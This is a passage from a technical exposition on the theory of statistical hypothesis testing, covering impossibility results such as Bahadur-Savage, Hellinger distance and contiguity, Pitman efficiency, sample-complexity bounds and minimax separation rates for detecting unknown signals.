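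Hoeffding and Wolfowitz also showed that two sets of distributions are distinguishable if the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* between them, which is the largest difference between $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ at any $x$, always exceeds some fixed positive number. This is sufficient because a large sample estimates the whole curve $F$ accurately, and the number of observations needed for a given accuracy has an upper bound that does not depend on $F$. Ermakov's waves do not meet the condition, because their distance from the uniform distribution is $1/(\pi k)$, which approaches zero as $k$ increases.

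If the wave can have at most 100 periods, the distance is at least 0.003 and the alternative is distinguishable from the null. Ermakov proves that, in general, a sequence of tests can have level approaching 0 and power approaching 1 at every distribution in the alternative exactly when the alternative is the union of a growing sequence of sets that are each distinguishable from the null, even if the whole union is not.

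Unknown nuisance quantities can also make sets indistinguishable. *The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions* (Hoeffding, 1956) gives an example in which the null is normal with mean 0 and any variance, and the alternative is normal with mean 1 and any variance. For a standard deviation of 100,000, the TV between samples of a million observations is only 0.004, and it approaches zero as the standard deviation grows. Charles Stein's 1945 sequential procedure avoids this problem by estimating the variance first and then deciding how many more observations to take.

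### When there is no common reference measure

Many natural sets of distributions have no common dominating measure. Larsson and colleagues give as examples the distributions on a bounded interval with a given mean, the symmetric distributions, and the distributions within a given total variation distance of a reference distribution. Kraft's theorem does not cover these sets, and its formula can be wrong for them.

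They illustrate the failure with one observation between 0 and 1. The null contains every *point mass*, a distribution that always produces the same number, and the alternative is the uniform distribution. Any mixture of finitely many point masses puts all its probability on finitely many points, where the uniform distribution puts none. The TV between them is therefore 1, so the formula would imply a perfect test. But a test with level 0.05 must reject with probability at most 0.05 at every number $x$, because one of the nulls always produces $x$. Averaging over $x$ shows that its power against the uniform distribution is also at most 0.05. With a second observation, rejecting when the two numbers differ gives a perfect test.

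Their 2026 theorem holds for any null and any alternative. It replaces each convex hull with a larger set that includes certain limits of mixtures, and the smallest worst-case risk is one minus the TV distance between these larger sets. A limit is included if, for any finite collection of tests, some mixture has rejection probabilities arbitrarily close to the limit's, so no test can separate it from all the mixtures. In the example, the uniform distribution is such a limit of mixtures of point masses, so the distance is 0 and the risk is 1.

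Some of the limits are not ordinary probability distributions because they are only *finitely additive*. The probabilities of finitely many disjoint events add up as usual, but those of infinitely many need not. For example, point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on have a limit that gives probability 1 to the set of all whole numbers but 0 to every finite subset.

Weak convergence, the more familiar idea of convergence between distributions, includes too many limits. Suppose the null contains the point masses below 0.5 and the alternative those above it. A test that rejects when the observation is above 0.5 never makes a mistake, yet the point mass at 0.5 is a weak limit of both sets. Le Cam had instead made the original formula hold by widening the definition of a test. But evaluating one of these generalised tests can require information that the data do not contain. In the example with point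 masses and the uniform distribution, it would require knowing whether the observation came from a distribution with a density.

Larsson and colleagues also point out mistakes in published proofs about minimax tests, including proofs in a 2017 paper on robust testing and a 2008 textbook. These proofs apply minimax theorems without satisfying the theorems' conditions. Larsson and colleagues leave open whether the conclusions are correct anyway.

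### No test for a mean of zero

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a stronger impossibility. For the null that the mean of a distribution is zero, a test can have no power above its level at *any* alternative, whereas Lehmann's two-sample test had some at all of them. Their result applies to any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

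- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
- Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
- The class contains all mixtures of any two of its members.

The class of all distributions with finite variance is one example.

The proof uses contamination. Let $Q$ be any alternative, with mean $m \ne 0$. For a large whole number $j$, choose a distribution $H_j$ in the class with mean $-(j-1)m$, and form

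$$G_j = \left(1 - \tfrac1j\right)Q + \tfrac1j H_j .$$

The mean of $G_j$ is $\tfrac{j-1}{j}m - \tfrac{j-1}{j}m = 0$, so $G_j$ belongs to the null. A sample of $n$ observations from $G_j$ contains nothing from $H_j$ with probability $(1 - 1/j)^n$, and in that case it is an ordinary sample from $Q$. For any test,

$$G_j(\text{reject}) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac1j\right)^n Q(\text{reject}).$$

For a fixed sample size, the factor on the right approaches 1 as $j$ grows. The false-alarm probability under $G_j$ is at most the level, so the power against $Q$ is also at most the level.

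For instance, let $Q$ be normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and let $n = 1{,}000$ and $j = 100{,}000$. Under the null distribution, on average one observation in 100,000 then comes from a distribution with mean −99,999, and the rest come from $Q$. About 99% of samples contain only observations from $Q$, so a test with power 0.95 against $Q$ has a false-alarm probability of at least 0.94 under this null distribution.

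Confidence intervals for the mean have the same problem. Suppose a procedure gives intervals that contain the true mean with probability at least 0.95 for every distribution in the class. Rejecting a mean of one million whenever the interval excludes it is a test with level 0.05, so its power is at most 0.05 against every other mean. The interval must therefore contain one million, or any other number, with probability at least 0.95 even if the true mean is 0.

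*On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems* (Romano, 2004) extends the result to other problems, including testing goodness of fit and testing whether a mean is rational.

### A t-test with a false-alarm rate of 0.9

The t-test is the usual test of whether a mean is zero. Its one-sided version divides the sample mean by an estimate of its standard error and, in large samples at level 0.05, rejects when the ratio exceeds about 1.645. For any fixed distribution with mean zero and finite positive variance, the false-alarm probability approaches 0.05 as the sample grows. But the sample size needed to get close to 0.05 depends on the distribution, and no sample size is large enough for all such distributions.

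A distribution with just two values demonstrates this. Let an observation equal $p$ with probability $1-p$ and $-(1-p)$ with probability $p$. Its mean is

$$p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0 .$$

With probability $(1-p)^n$, all $n$ observations equal $p$. The sample mean is then positive and the estimated standard error is zero, so the t-test rejects. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $p \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-7}$, this probability is 0.9, so a t-test with a nominal level of 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of at least 0.9.

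An analyst would notice a million identical observations, but we can hide the problem by multiplying every value by 100,000 and then adding to each a random amount drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. The mean is still zero. Typical observations now lie between about −0.99 and 1.01, with an average of 0.01, while about one in 9.5 million is near −100,000. In nine out of ten samples of a million, the rare value does not appear, and the t statistic is about 18. An insurer's profits can have this shape, with small gains in most years and an enormous loss in a rare one, and no statistic computed from the gains can reveal a loss that has not happened yet.

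Romano points out that under most nonparametric assumptions, the t-test's largest false-alarm probability is 1 at every sample size. Switching to another test doesn't help because, by Bahadur and Savage's theorem, any test that controls false alarms over the whole class of distributions has no useful power.

### Conditional independence

Ice-cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather, but they may be unrelated among days with the same temperature. If so, they are *conditionally independent* given temperature. Researchers who try to infer causes from observational data rely heavily on tests of this property. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no such test can work without further assumptions.

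Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be three variables whose joint distribution has a density. The null contains all such distributions for which $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$. If a test controls its level over this null, its power is no greater than its level against any alternative, at any sample size. This remains true when all three variables are restricted to fixed bounds.

The proof hides $X$ in the digits of $Z$. Suppose an observation has $X = 0.628315$ and $Z = 0.731409$, each rounded to six decimal places. Appending the digits of $X$ to those of $Z$ gives a new value, $Z = 0.731409628315$. The data have changed by less than a millionth, but anyone who knows the new $Z$ also knows the rounded $X$. $Y$ then adds no information about $X$, so $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$. Adding noise too small to disturb the hidden digits gives the distribution a density,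 so it belongs to the null.

A test could check for $X$ at one particular place in the digits of $Z$, but there are many ways to hide $X$. Shah and Peters show that, for any test, at least one of these ways produces a null distribution under which the test rejects almost as often as under the original alternative.

Unlike in Bahadur and Savage's problem, some alternatives here are at a TV distance of at least 1/24 from every distribution in the null. But the distance between individual distributions is again misleading, because mixtures of nulls come arbitrarily close to every alternative. The waves were the reverse case, in which mixtures of alternatives came arbitrarily close to the uniform null density.

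Ordinary independence does not have this problem. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, randomly re-pairing their observed values doesn't change their joint distribution. A *permutation test* compares the original pairing with random ones, and controls false alarms without assumptions about the two distributions. If $Z$ has only two possible values, the analyst can run a permutation test within each group of observations that share a value of $Z$. The problem arises when $Z$ is continuous, because no two observations then share a value.

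### Getting tests back by restricting the class

The standard reply to these results is to assume more about the distributions. Bahadur and Savage's proof needs rare values that can be arbitrarily far away, which a limit on the variance rules out. Suppose the null mean is 0, the alternative mean is 0.1 and the variance is at most 1. Contamination would have to affect at least about 1% of the observations to bring a mean of 0.1 back to 0 within the variance limit, so a large sample would contain many contaminated observations.

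Under this restriction, a simple test rejects the null when the sample mean exceeds 0.05. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that an average is far from its expected value, each error probability is at most $400/n$. So 8,000 observations are enough for a level of 0.05 and power of 0.95, compared with 1,080 when the data are normal with variance 1.

With smaller samples, a randomised test can have some power when every non-randomised test has none. Hoeffding considered all distributions with variance 1 and mean either $-h$ or $h$. With 100 observations and $h = 0.04$, every test that always gives the same answer for the same data has a worst-case risk of at least 1, but a test that sometimes tosses a coin can have a worst-case risk below 1.

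Useful tests also exist for bounded data if there is a gap between the null and alternative means. The minimax test for a single observation between 0 and 1 has a worst-case risk below 1, so by the block argument a large enough sample can make both error probabilities as small as desired.

The t-test needs a different restriction. The two-value distribution that defeated it lies entirely between −1 and 1, so a bound on the data does not save it. Novak (2020), in *On the T-test*, shows that the normal and Student approximations to the t statistic fail to hold uniformly even over bounded distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Hoeffding found a condition that works, a fixed limit $M$ on the third absolute moment relative to the standard deviation:

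$$E|X-\mu|^3 \le M\sigma^3 .$$

The ratio of the left side to $\sigma^3$ is about 1.6 for a normal distribution and about 3,080 for the two-value example. If $M$ is fixed and the alternatives have means at least a given number of standard errors above zero, the largest risk of the t-test approaches the minimax risk as the sample grows.

Changing the hypotheses can also make them distinguishable. Hoeffding put no limit on the third moment and compared distributions by the ratio of mean to standard deviation. Ratios of −0.1 and 0.1 are distinguishable, and with 2,000 observations a test based on the sign of the sample mean is wrong at most 5% of the time. Ratios of 0 and 0.2 are just as far apart but indistinguishable, because a tiny amount of contamination can reduce a positive ratio to zero by lowering the mean and inflating the standard deviation. Reducing the ratio to −0.1 takes about 1%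 contamination, which a large sample will reveal.

Hoeffding showed that a mean of zero remains indistinguishable from a fixed positive ratio even if every distribution in both sets is normal except for an arbitrarily small share of contamination. Choosing the sample size as the data arrive does not help unless the expected number of observations can be infinite.

For conditional independence, the restriction has to apply to the null. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) shows that tests become possible if the conditional distributions of $X$ and $Y$ cannot vary wildly with $Z$, which excludes the hidden digits. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts $X$ from $Z$ and $Y$ from $Z$, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation, and checks whether the average product is close to zero. Under mild conditions, its false-alarm rate approaches the intended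 level if the mean squared error of each prediction, measured against the true conditional mean, shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The test therefore relies on a sufficiently accurate prediction method instead of an assumption about the whole joint distribution. It can still miss dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated on average.

The sample cannot confirm the assumptions that make these tests valid. If each observation from a normal distribution has a one in ten billion chance of being replaced by an extreme value, the mean can change by any amount, yet the total variation distance between samples of a million from the original and altered distributions is at most 0.0001. A limit on the variance or the third moment has to come from knowledge of how the data arise.

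## From 1960: alternatives that approach the null as the sample grows

When the null and the alternative each contain a single distribution, a large enough sample separates them almost perfectly, even with an inefficient test. Suppose a normal mean has shifted from zero by a tenth of a standard deviation and there are 10,000 observations. At level 0.05, the best test misses the shift less than once in a billion times, and so does a test that uses only the sign of each observation. Nearly every sensible test has power approaching 1 against a fixed alternative as the sample grows, so this limit cannot show which test is better or how small a departure a test can detect.

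The statistician Edwin Pitman, in lectures in the late 1940s, let the alternative move towards the null as the sample size $n$ grows, at a rate that keeps the power between the level and 1. Lucien Le Cam built a general theory on this idea from 1960. These *local alternatives* are used to get good approximations, and don't imply that the truth depends on the sample size. For example, with 100 observations and a shift of 0.1, the actual power is 0.26. If the shift stays at 0.1 as $n$ grows, the power tends to 1. If the shift is instead $1/\sqrt{n}$, which equals 0.1 when $n = 100$, the power stays at 0.26.

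### Hellinger distance and its product rule

To find the right rate, we need to know how the distance between two samples grows with $n$. Total variation distance (TV) follows no simple rule, but *Hellinger distance* does. For two densities $p$ and $q$,

$$H^2(P,Q) = \tfrac12\int (\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2 = 1 - \int\sqrt{pq}.$$

Expanding the square gives the second form, since each density integrates to 1. The integral $\rho = \int\sqrt{pq}$ is the *affinity* of the two distributions. It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never produce the same data.

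The joint density of $n$ independent observations is the product of the individual densities, so its square root is also a product, and the integral splits into $n$ equal factors:

$$\int\!\cdots\!\int \sqrt{p(x_1)q(x_1)}\cdots\sqrt{p(x_n)q(x_n)}\;dx_1\cdots dx_n = \rho^n.$$

Writing $P^n$ and $Q^n$ for the distributions of the whole samples, this gives the product rule

$$1-H^2(P^n,Q^n) = \left(1-H^2(P,Q)\right)^n .$$

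Hellinger distance is useful for testing because it limits TV from both sides:

$$H^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Both inequalities come from writing $|p-q|$ as $|\sqrt p-\sqrt q|\,(\sqrt p+\sqrt q)$. The second factor is at least as large as the first, so $|p-q|$ is at least $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$, and integrating gives the lower limit. For the upper limit, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

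$$\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \tfrac12\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2 \cdot \tfrac12\int(\sqrt p+\sqrt q)^2 = (1-\rho)(1+\rho).$$

An inequality of this kind goes back to Kraft, according to *On the total variation and Hellinger distance between signed measures*.

### Three regimes

The smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities is one minus the TV between the samples. Call it $S_n$. Applying the inequalities to whole samples gives

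$$1-\sqrt{1-\rho^{2n}} \;\le\; S_n \;\le\; \rho^n .$$

For a fixed alternative, $\rho$ is a constant below 1, so the errors shrink exponentially. If the alternative moves, what matters is $nH^2$, where $H$ is the distance for a single observation:

- If $nH^2 \to 0$, then $\rho^n = (1-H^2)^n \ge 1-nH^2 \to 1$. The lower bound on $S_n$ approaches 1, so the TV between the samples vanishes. Power is at most level plus TV, so the power of every test falls to its level.
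- If $nH^2 \to \infty$, then $\rho^n \le e^{-nH^2} \to 0$. Both error probabilities of the likelihood ratio test with threshold 1 vanish.
- If $nH^2$ approaches a positive number $c$, then $\rho^n \to e^{-c}$. The smallest sum of errors stays strictly between 0 and 1.

Lehmann and Romano state the result for any sequence of alternatives, whether or not $nH^2$ settles down. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are its lower and upper limits (lim inf and lim sup), then

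$$1-\sqrt{1-e^{-2c_2}} \;\le\; \liminf S_n \;\le\; \limsup S_n \;\le\; e^{-c_1}.$$

In large samples, therefore, every test has error probabilities that sum to at least 0.86 when $nH^2 = 0.01$, while some test has a sum of at most 0.05 when $nH^2 = 3$.

### Where the 1/√n scale comes from

In most textbook models, the density $p_\theta$ changes smoothly with a parameter $\theta$. The technical condition is that $\sqrt{p_\theta}$ has a derivative in the mean-square sense. Let $s$ be the *score*, the derivative of $\log p_\theta$ with respect to $\theta$. A small change $\delta$ in the parameter changes $\sqrt{p_\theta}$ by about $\tfrac12\delta s\sqrt{p_\theta}$, so

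$$H^2 \approx \tfrac12\int \tfrac14\delta^2 s^2 p_\theta = \frac{\delta^2 I}{8}, \qquad I = \int s^2 p_\theta .$$

$I$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to the parameter. It equals 1 for the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$ for a success rate $\theta$.

Since $nH^2$ is about $n\delta^2I/8$, it approaches a positive number when $\delta = h/\sqrt n$ for a fixed $h$. Changes much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ are undetectable, and much larger ones are easy to detect. The rate is $1/\sqrt n$ because $H^2 \approx \delta^2I/8$ depends on the square of $\delta$. Halving the change divides $H^2$ by four, so detecting it requires four times as many observations.

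### Contiguity and the limiting power

Between the two extremes, we can calculate the power itself. Le Cam's main tool was *contiguity*. A sequence of alternatives $Q_n$ is contiguous to a sequence of nulls $P_n$ if, for every sequence of events $E_n$,

$$P_n(E_n)\to 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad Q_n(E_n)\to 0 .$$

If the alternatives are contiguous to the null, a test whose false-alarm probability vanishes also has vanishing power. Contiguity requires more than that the two distributions allow the same data. Samples from normal distributions with means 0 and $\xi_n$ can take the same values, but Lehmann and Romano show that contiguity holds only if $\sqrt n\,\xi_n$ stays bounded. If $\sqrt n\,\xi_n$ grows without limit, the probability that the sample mean exceeds $\xi_n/2$ approaches 0 under the null and 1 under the alternative.

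Contiguity makes it possible to work out how a statistic behaves under the alternative from its behaviour under the null, which is usually simpler. Let $Z$ be the sum of the scores of all the observations, divided by $\sqrt n$. Le Cam showed that in a smooth model with $\delta=h/\sqrt n$, the log likelihood ratio is approximately

$$hZ - \tfrac12h^2I,$$

and $Z$ is approximately normal under the null, with mean 0 and variance $I$. To get its distribution under the alternative, multiply the null density by the likelihood ratio:

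$$e^{-z^2/(2I)}\cdot e^{hz-h^2I/2} = e^{-(z-hI)^2/(2I)} .$$

The result is again normal with variance $I$, but its mean is now $hI$. The approximation also holds under the alternative because, by contiguity, the probability that it fails tends to zero there too.

The test that rejects when $Z$ exceeds $u\sqrt I$, with $u=1.645$ for level 0.05, therefore has limiting power

$$\Phi\!\left(h\sqrt I - u\right).$$

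No test with the same limiting level has a higher limiting power. Since $Z$ does not depend on $h$, the same test, Rao's *score test*, is best for every positive $h$. In large samples, every smooth one-parameter problem thus behaves like testing for a shift in a normal mean, for which the formula is exact. When testing a success rate of 0.5 against 0.6 with 100 trials, $h$ is 1 and $\sqrt I$ is 2, so the formula gives a power of 0.64, as does an exact binomial calculation.

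The best test against nearby alternatives may be poor against distant ones. Lehmann and Romano's example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Its score for a shift from zero is $2x/(1+x^2)$, which is close to zero for large $x$. With 100 observations, the score test detects a shift of 0.3 about two thirds of the time but almost never detects a shift of 100.

### Comparing tests near the null

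Local alternatives also show how much power a simpler or more robust test loses. For many tests, the limiting power has the form $\Phi(he-u)$, where $e$, the test's *efficacy*, is at most $\sqrt I$. Power depends on the sample size only through $\sqrt n\,\delta e$, so a test with half the efficacy needs four times as many observations to reach the same power. The squared ratio of two tests' efficacies is their *Pitman efficiency*.

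Besides the t-test, two common tests of whether a symmetric distribution is centred at zero are the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The sign test counts positive observations. The Wilcoxon test ranks the observations by distance from zero and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. For normal data, Lehmann and Romano give the sign test an efficiency of $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ relative to the t-test, so it needs about 57% more observations. The Wilcoxon test has an efficiency of 0.955. With 100 observations and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, these figures imply power of about 0.91 for the t-test, 0.90 for the Wilcoxon test and 0.77 for the sign test.

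The ranking depends on the distribution. For the double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal, the sign test is the best of these three tests and needs half as many observations as the t-test. The Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test is at least 0.864 for every symmetric distribution with a finite variance. It can be arbitrarily high, because a few extreme values inflate the variance but barely affect the ranks.

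Pitman efficiency is a single number for all levels and powers, whereas the true ratio of sample sizes depends on both. Other definitions keep the alternative fixed and let the level go to 0 or the power go to 1. Lehmann and Romano prefer Pitman's because researchers usually hold the level fixed, and because tests differ most in practice when the truth is close to the null. Janssen's *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (2003) makes a similar case against *intermediate* alternatives, which approach the null more slowly than contiguous ones. Contiguous alternatives can reveal differences between competing tests, but efficiency against intermediate ones is only a kind of consistency.

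### When the scale is not 1/√n

The $1/\sqrt n$ scale requires a smooth model. Let the null be the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ and the alternative the uniform distribution on $[0,1+\delta]$. Their densities are 1 and $1/(1+\delta)$ where they overlap, so

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta}}, \qquad H^2 = 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta}} \approx \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

Here $H^2$ is proportional to $\delta$, not $\delta^2$, so $nH^2$ approaches a positive number when $\delta$ is proportional to $1/n$. With a million observations, the detectable change is around a millionth, compared with a thousandth in a smooth model.

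An obvious test rejects when the largest observation exceeds 1. It never raises a false alarm, and its power is

$$1-(1+\delta)^{-n}.$$

With 100 observations, the TV between the uniform null and its alternative is 0.63 for $\delta=0.01$ and 0.095 for $\delta=0.001$. Shifting a normal mean by about 0.025 gives the same single-observation TV as the uniform alternative with $\delta=0.01$, but with 100 observations the TV for the normal pair is only 0.10. The TV for one observation is therefore a poor guide to the sample size required.

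The uniform alternatives are not contiguous to the null when $\delta=h/n$. An observation above 1 is impossible under the null, but the probability of seeing at least one approaches $1-e^{-h}$ under the alternative. Oosterhoff and van Zwet, in *A note on contiguity and Hellinger distance*, found two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for contiguity. One is that the sum of the squared Hellinger distances over all observations, which is $nH^2$ for identically distributed data, stays bounded. The other, which appears in the proof as reprinted in *Contiguity and Hellinger Distance*, is that the expected number of observations with likelihood ratios above a cutoff, computed under the alternative, approaches zero as the cutoff grows. The uniform pair satisfies the first condition but not the second, because an observation above 1 has an infinite likelihood ratio and the expected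 number of such observations approaches $h$.

Other scales are possible. Lehmann and Romano consider shifts of the density proportional to $e^{-|x|^\beta}$, which has a sharper peak for smaller $\beta$. The scale is $1/\sqrt n$ for $\beta$ above 1/2 and $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ at exactly 1/2. For $\beta$ below 1/2, it is $n^{-1/(1+2\beta)}$, so with $\beta = 1/4$ and a million observations, the detectable shift is around one ten-thousandth.

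Two problems with the same $nH^2$ can have different error probabilities. The table gives the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities in large samples.

| $nH^2$ | Lower bound | Normal, shifted mean | Uniform, longer interval | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

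The difference matters most when a test barely beats guessing. Suppose we want the sum of errors to be $1-\gamma$ for some small $\gamma$. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that the required sample size lies between $\gamma^2/H^2$ and $\gamma/H^2$, up to constant factors, and that some pairs of distributions attain each bound. The normal pair attains the lower bound and the uniform pair attains the upper. For $\gamma=0.01$ and the same small $H$, the uniform pair needs about 64 times as many observations as the normal pair.

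### When one error matters more than the other

The smallest sum of errors weights false alarms and misses equally, so it stays the same when the null and the alternative are swapped. At a fixed level, however, the swap can change the power a great deal. For the uniform pair with $\delta=0.01$, 100 observations and level 0.05, the best test has power 0.65 when the alternative is the longer interval. The power is only 0.14 when the alternative is the shorter interval, because every sample it can produce is also possible under the null.

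The required sample size can be just as asymmetric. If both error probabilities must be at most $\varepsilon$, it is $\log(1/\varepsilon)/H^2$ up to a constant factor. If the false-alarm target is $a$ and the miss target is $b$, Hellinger distance alone gives only a range, from

$$\frac{\log(1/\max(a,b))}{H^2} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\log(1/\min(a,b))}{H^2},$$

again up to constants. For targets of one in a million and one in ten, the two ends differ by a factor of 6.

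Pensia and colleagues show with a simple example that both ends can occur. One distribution always produces 0, and the other produces 1, representing a defective item, with a small probability, say 0.01. If the null is that there are no defects, the test rejects if the sample contains any. It never raises a false alarm, and 230 items bring the miss probability below 0.1, however strict the false-alarm target. Swapping the null and the alternative leaves the Hellinger distance unchanged, but now only a sample without defects can support rejection. Under the new null, a defect rate of 1%, such a sample occurs with probability $0.99^n$, so it takes about 1,370 items to bring the false-alarm probability down to one in a million.

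To capture the difference, Pensia and colleagues use a family of affinities that weight the two distributions unequally:

$$\rho_\lambda = \int p^{\lambda}q^{1-\lambda}, \qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where $p$ is the null density and $q$ the alternative. Setting $\lambda=\tfrac12$ gives the ordinary affinity, and every $\rho_\lambda$ obeys the same product rule. Their result gives the sample size up to a constant factor whenever both targets are at most 1/8 and $H^2$ is at most 0.125.

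Their proof treats three ranges of error targets separately. Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, replaced it with a shorter proof and a single formula for the average error under prior probabilities. Apart from rounding to whole numbers, its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 4. Converted to separate targets, with $A=\log(1/a)$ and $B=\log(1/b)$, the formula becomes

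$$n \;\approx\; \frac{AB}{A+B}\cdot\frac{1}{\log(1/\rho_\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda=\frac{B}{A+B},$$

up to a constant factor. In the defect example, this is about $100B$ when the null is no defects and $100A$ when the null is a 1% defect rate, close to the exact counts. For a shifted normal mean, the direction makes no difference. With a shift of 0.1, meeting the same two targets takes about 3,640 observations whichever distribution is the null.

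Prior probabilities matter when one hypothesis is rarely true. If it has prior probability $\pi$, always choosing the other one gives an average error of $\pi$ without any data. Pensia and colleagues show that reducing this error to $\pi/4$ requires a sample size of roughly the entropy of the prior divided by the mutual information between the hypothesis and one observation. The entropy measures the initial uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and the mutual information measures how much one observation reduces that uncertainty on average. The classical theory of fixed alternatives gives a sample size of $\log(1/\text{error})/H^2$, which can be far too large. In the defect example, if defects are possible only with a small prior probability $\pi$, it is too large by a factor that grows like $\log(1/\pi)$.

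The results also apply to Huber's robust tests for neighbourhoods in total variation distance. The formula for the least favourable pair gives the sample size for the whole robust problem.

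## From 1979: how far away an unknown alternative must be

In a smooth model with one parameter, a test can detect a shift of about $1/\sqrt n$ from a sample of size $n$. Such a test is designed for one particular kind of departure from the null. Often the form of the departure is unknown, so the alternative is a large set of distributions. Mixtures of these distributions can be much closer to the null than any single member of the set. Detection then usually requires a distance much larger than $1/\sqrt n$, and for some sets no distance is large enough.

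In *On the minimax detection of imperfectly known signal in a white Gaussian noise*, Burnašev (1979) studied how to tell noise alone from noise plus a signal when the signal can be any member of a known set. Starting in the 1980s, the statistician Yuri Ingster worked out how strong such signals must be for one test to detect all of them.

### The separation rate

Ingster and Suslina (2000), in *Minimax Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing for Ellipsoids and Besov Bodies*, explain that the set of alternatives usually has to be restricted in two ways. As in Lehmann's theory, there must be an indifference zone, so the statistician removes a ball of radius $\rho$ around the null and tries to detect everything outside it. In most problems the remaining set is still too large, so the alternatives must also satisfy another condition, such as having a smooth density.

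To determine how small $\rho$ can be, *Non Asymptotic Minimax Rates of Testing in Signal Detection* (Baraud, 2000) fixes a level $\alpha$ and a largest acceptable miss probability, here called $\beta$. The critical radius $\rho^*$ is the smallest $\rho$ at which some test of level $\alpha$ misses every remaining alternative with probability at most $\beta$. The *separation rate* is the order of $\rho^*$ as a function of the sample size, ignoring constant factors. As long as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay fixed, their values affect only those factors.

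Any particular test gives an upper limit on $\rho^*$. The easy half of the Kraft-Le Cam theorem gives a lower limit. It states that no test works at distance $\rho$ if some mixture of alternatives at that distance is close to the null in total variation.

### A mixture with random signs

Suppose there are $d$ unknown quantities $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d$, and the data are

$$y_i = \theta_i + \frac{z_i}{\sqrt n}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,d,$$

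where the $z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Averaging $n$ independent measurements of each quantity, with noise variance 1, produces data of this form. The null is that every $\theta_i$ is zero. The alternative is that the vector $\theta$ has length at least $\rho$, so $\sum\theta_i^2 \ge \rho^2$.

If the statistician knew the direction of $\theta$, the problem would reduce to detecting a shift in a normal mean, and a length of a few times $1/\sqrt n$ would be enough. To see how much longer $\theta$ must be when its direction is unknown, we can set each coordinate to $+\rho/\sqrt d$ or $-\rho/\sqrt d$ by tossing a fair coin. Every resulting vector has length exactly $\rho$.

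Let $L$ be the likelihood ratio of this mixture to the null. It is an average over all $2^d$ patterns of signs, so its total variation distance from the null is hard to calculate directly. The *chi-square divergence*, which is the variance of $L$ under the null, is much easier. Since $L$ has mean 1 under the null,

$$\chi^2 = E_0(L-1)^2 = E_0L^2 - 1,$$

and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12E_0|L-1| \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

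Squaring $L$ turns the average over sign patterns into an average over pairs of patterns. For two mean vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$, a short normal calculation shows that the product of their likelihood ratios has expectation

$$E_0\left[L_\theta L_{\theta'}\right] = \exp\!\Big(n\sum_i\theta_i\theta_i'\Big).$$

If both vectors have independent random signs, each product $\theta_i\theta_i'$ equals $\rho^2/d$ or $-\rho^2/d$ with equal probability. The average of $e^x$ and $e^{-x}$ is $\cosh x$, so each coordinate contributes a factor of $\cosh(n\rho^2/d)$. Therefore

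$$1+\chi^2 = \cosh\!\left(\frac{n\rho^2}{d}\right)^{\!d} \le \exp\!\left(\frac{n^2\rho^4}{2d}\right),$$

where the last step uses $\cosh x \le e^{x^2/2}$.

The divergence is small when $n^2\rho^4$ is much smaller than $d$, which means that $\rho$ is much smaller than

$$\frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Below this scale, the worst-case risk of every test is close to 1. Baraud gives explicit constants for this limit, for any number of coordinates and any noise level. For instance, no test can have both error probabilities of at most 0.05 unless $\rho$ is at least $1.30\,d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$.

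A variant of the argument limits the power at a given level. The difference between power and level is the covariance, under the null, of $L$ and the test's probability of rejecting. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so

$$\text{power} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\chi^2}$$

for some alternative in the mixture, whatever the test.

### Adding up the squares

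A simple test that rejects when $T = n\sum y_i^2$ is too large works just above this scale. Under the null, $T$ has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. A vector of length $\rho$ adds $n\rho^2$ to the mean. The test therefore has high power once $n\rho^2$ is several times $\sqrt{2d}$, which means $\rho$ must be a large enough multiple of $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. For large $d$, a multiple of 2.2 is enough for power 0.95 at level 0.05.

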